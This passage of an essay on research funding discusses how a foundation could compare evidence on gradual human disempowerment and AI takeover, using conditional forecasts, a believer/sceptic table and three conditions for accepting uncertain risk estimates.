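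Conversation logs could create a new streetlight effect, in which researchers focus on the risks that logs can measure because a company has millions of them and results take only months. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude to encourage people to use their own judgement, and severe cases fell from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 13,000. That would be good for Claude's users. But if companies replaced half their managers with AI in the same years, anyone who relied on this indicator would still conclude that the danger had fallen.

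A foundation can guard against this by asking how much an indicator would differ if the danger were real. Suppose it gives a serious risk of gradual disempowerment a 10% chance. It thinks worrying conversations would become more common in 80% of the worlds where the risk is serious, and in 70% of the others. Seeing that increase should raise its credence only to about 11%. Now suppose it studies whether governments listen less to citizens as workers' share of income falls, and expects to find this in 60% of the serious worlds and 20% of the others. Finding it should raise the credence to 25%. The second study may take longer and cost more, but the foundation would learn much more about the risk from it.

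#### Forecasts with a condition attached

A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if something else happens first. It can connect an early sign to a distant catastrophe. The foundation might ask the believer and the sceptic how their estimates would change if, by 2032, governments had become clearly less responsive to public opinion in countries where workers' share of income had fallen sharply. Their answers might look like this:

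| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate today | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance that governments become less responsive | 60% | 10% |
| Estimate if they do | 16% | 3% |
| Estimate if they do not | 1% | 0.2% |

The possible future estimates in each column, weighted by their chances, must average to that person's current estimate. The believer has a 60% chance of moving to 16% and a 40% chance of moving to 1%, which averages to her current 10%. The two people's estimates now differ by a factor of twenty, but observing whether governments become less responsive would lead them to the same decision. If governments become less responsive, both people will be above the break-even point of 1.7% and should support the disempowerment grant. Otherwise, both will be below it and should support the takeover grant.

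This works only if the forecast's condition is met. If workers' share of income doesn't fall much by 2032, nobody will learn how governments respond to a large fall. Governments may also become less responsive for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 25% figure for democracies turning authoritarian, for example, is conditional on rapid AI progress. To judge how much AI contributes to that risk, a funder would need to compare the figure with the same experts' estimate for slow progress.

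If the foundation waits and people's ability to respond declines along with their influence, a clear result in 2032 might come too late for the most useful grants. This is a reason to fund some preparation now, such as drafting policies that a government could adopt quickly if the signs were bad.

### Conditions for a claim without a number

Accepting wide probability ranges may seem to let applicants win funding for any frightening story. For example, an applicant might claim that AI-written music will slowly destroy people's ability to cooperate and bring down civilization. Nobody can prove him wrong, so he proposes a range of 0% to 20%. The midpoint, 10%, is twice Carlsmith's original estimate for AI takeover. A foundation that accepted this reasoning would soon run out of money.

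It could demand a well-founded probability, but that would exclude takeover along with the music. A better response is to require three things before it accepts any range:

1. a mechanism that explains who would do what, and why others would not stop them
2. a consequence that people could observe within a few years, and that would be less likely if the story were false
3. a finding that would make the applicant lower the estimate, stated in advance along with roughly how far it would fall

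The third condition is necessary because a person can predict an observable consequence and then, if it does not appear, say it is late. The applicant with the theory about music might predict that people who listen to many AI-written songs will become worse at working in groups. If an experiment found no difference and he still kept his estimate at 20%, the foundation could turn him down without having to prove his story impossible.

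Gradual disempowerment partly meets the first condition. The mechanism by which most citizens could lose influence to owners and officials is reasonably complete, but the mechanism by which the owners and officials would lose power too is less complete. An applicant should therefore say which outcome the project addresses, and an applicant who claims that everybody will lose power has to answer Davidson's objections.

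The early steps of the argument meet the second condition fairly well. Within a decade, researchers could check whether governments were paying less attention to citizens, and whether firms that kept people in charge of important decisions were losing ground to firms that didn't. Estimates of whether the loss of influence is permanent will still rest mostly on judgement.

For the third, supporters could commit, as the believer did, to lowering their estimate from 10% to 1% if governments stay responsive where workers' income has fallen. Critics should make similar commitments, since a sceptic whose estimate would stay at 0.5% whatever happened is not responding to evidence either.

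A foundation should apply the same conditions to work on takeover, or it will again favour that risk because it is familiar. Carlsmith's premises describe a mechanism, and tests of AI systems provide observations. But an applicant who counts bad behaviour in those tests as evidence of danger, and never counts good behaviour as evidence against it, would fail the third condition even with a probability for every step.

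An applicant who meets the conditions should be included in the comparison, and the size of the grant can then depend on how much of the argument people can check. For gradual disempowerment, this favours research on the early steps over an expensive programme that assumes the loss would be permanent. Some real dangers will not meet the conditions at first because nobody has had time to work out the details, so a foundation could pay someone for a few months to look for a mechanism and a test. If several capable people tried and none could identify a result that could count against the claimed danger, the foundation would have a good reason to spend its money elsewhere.
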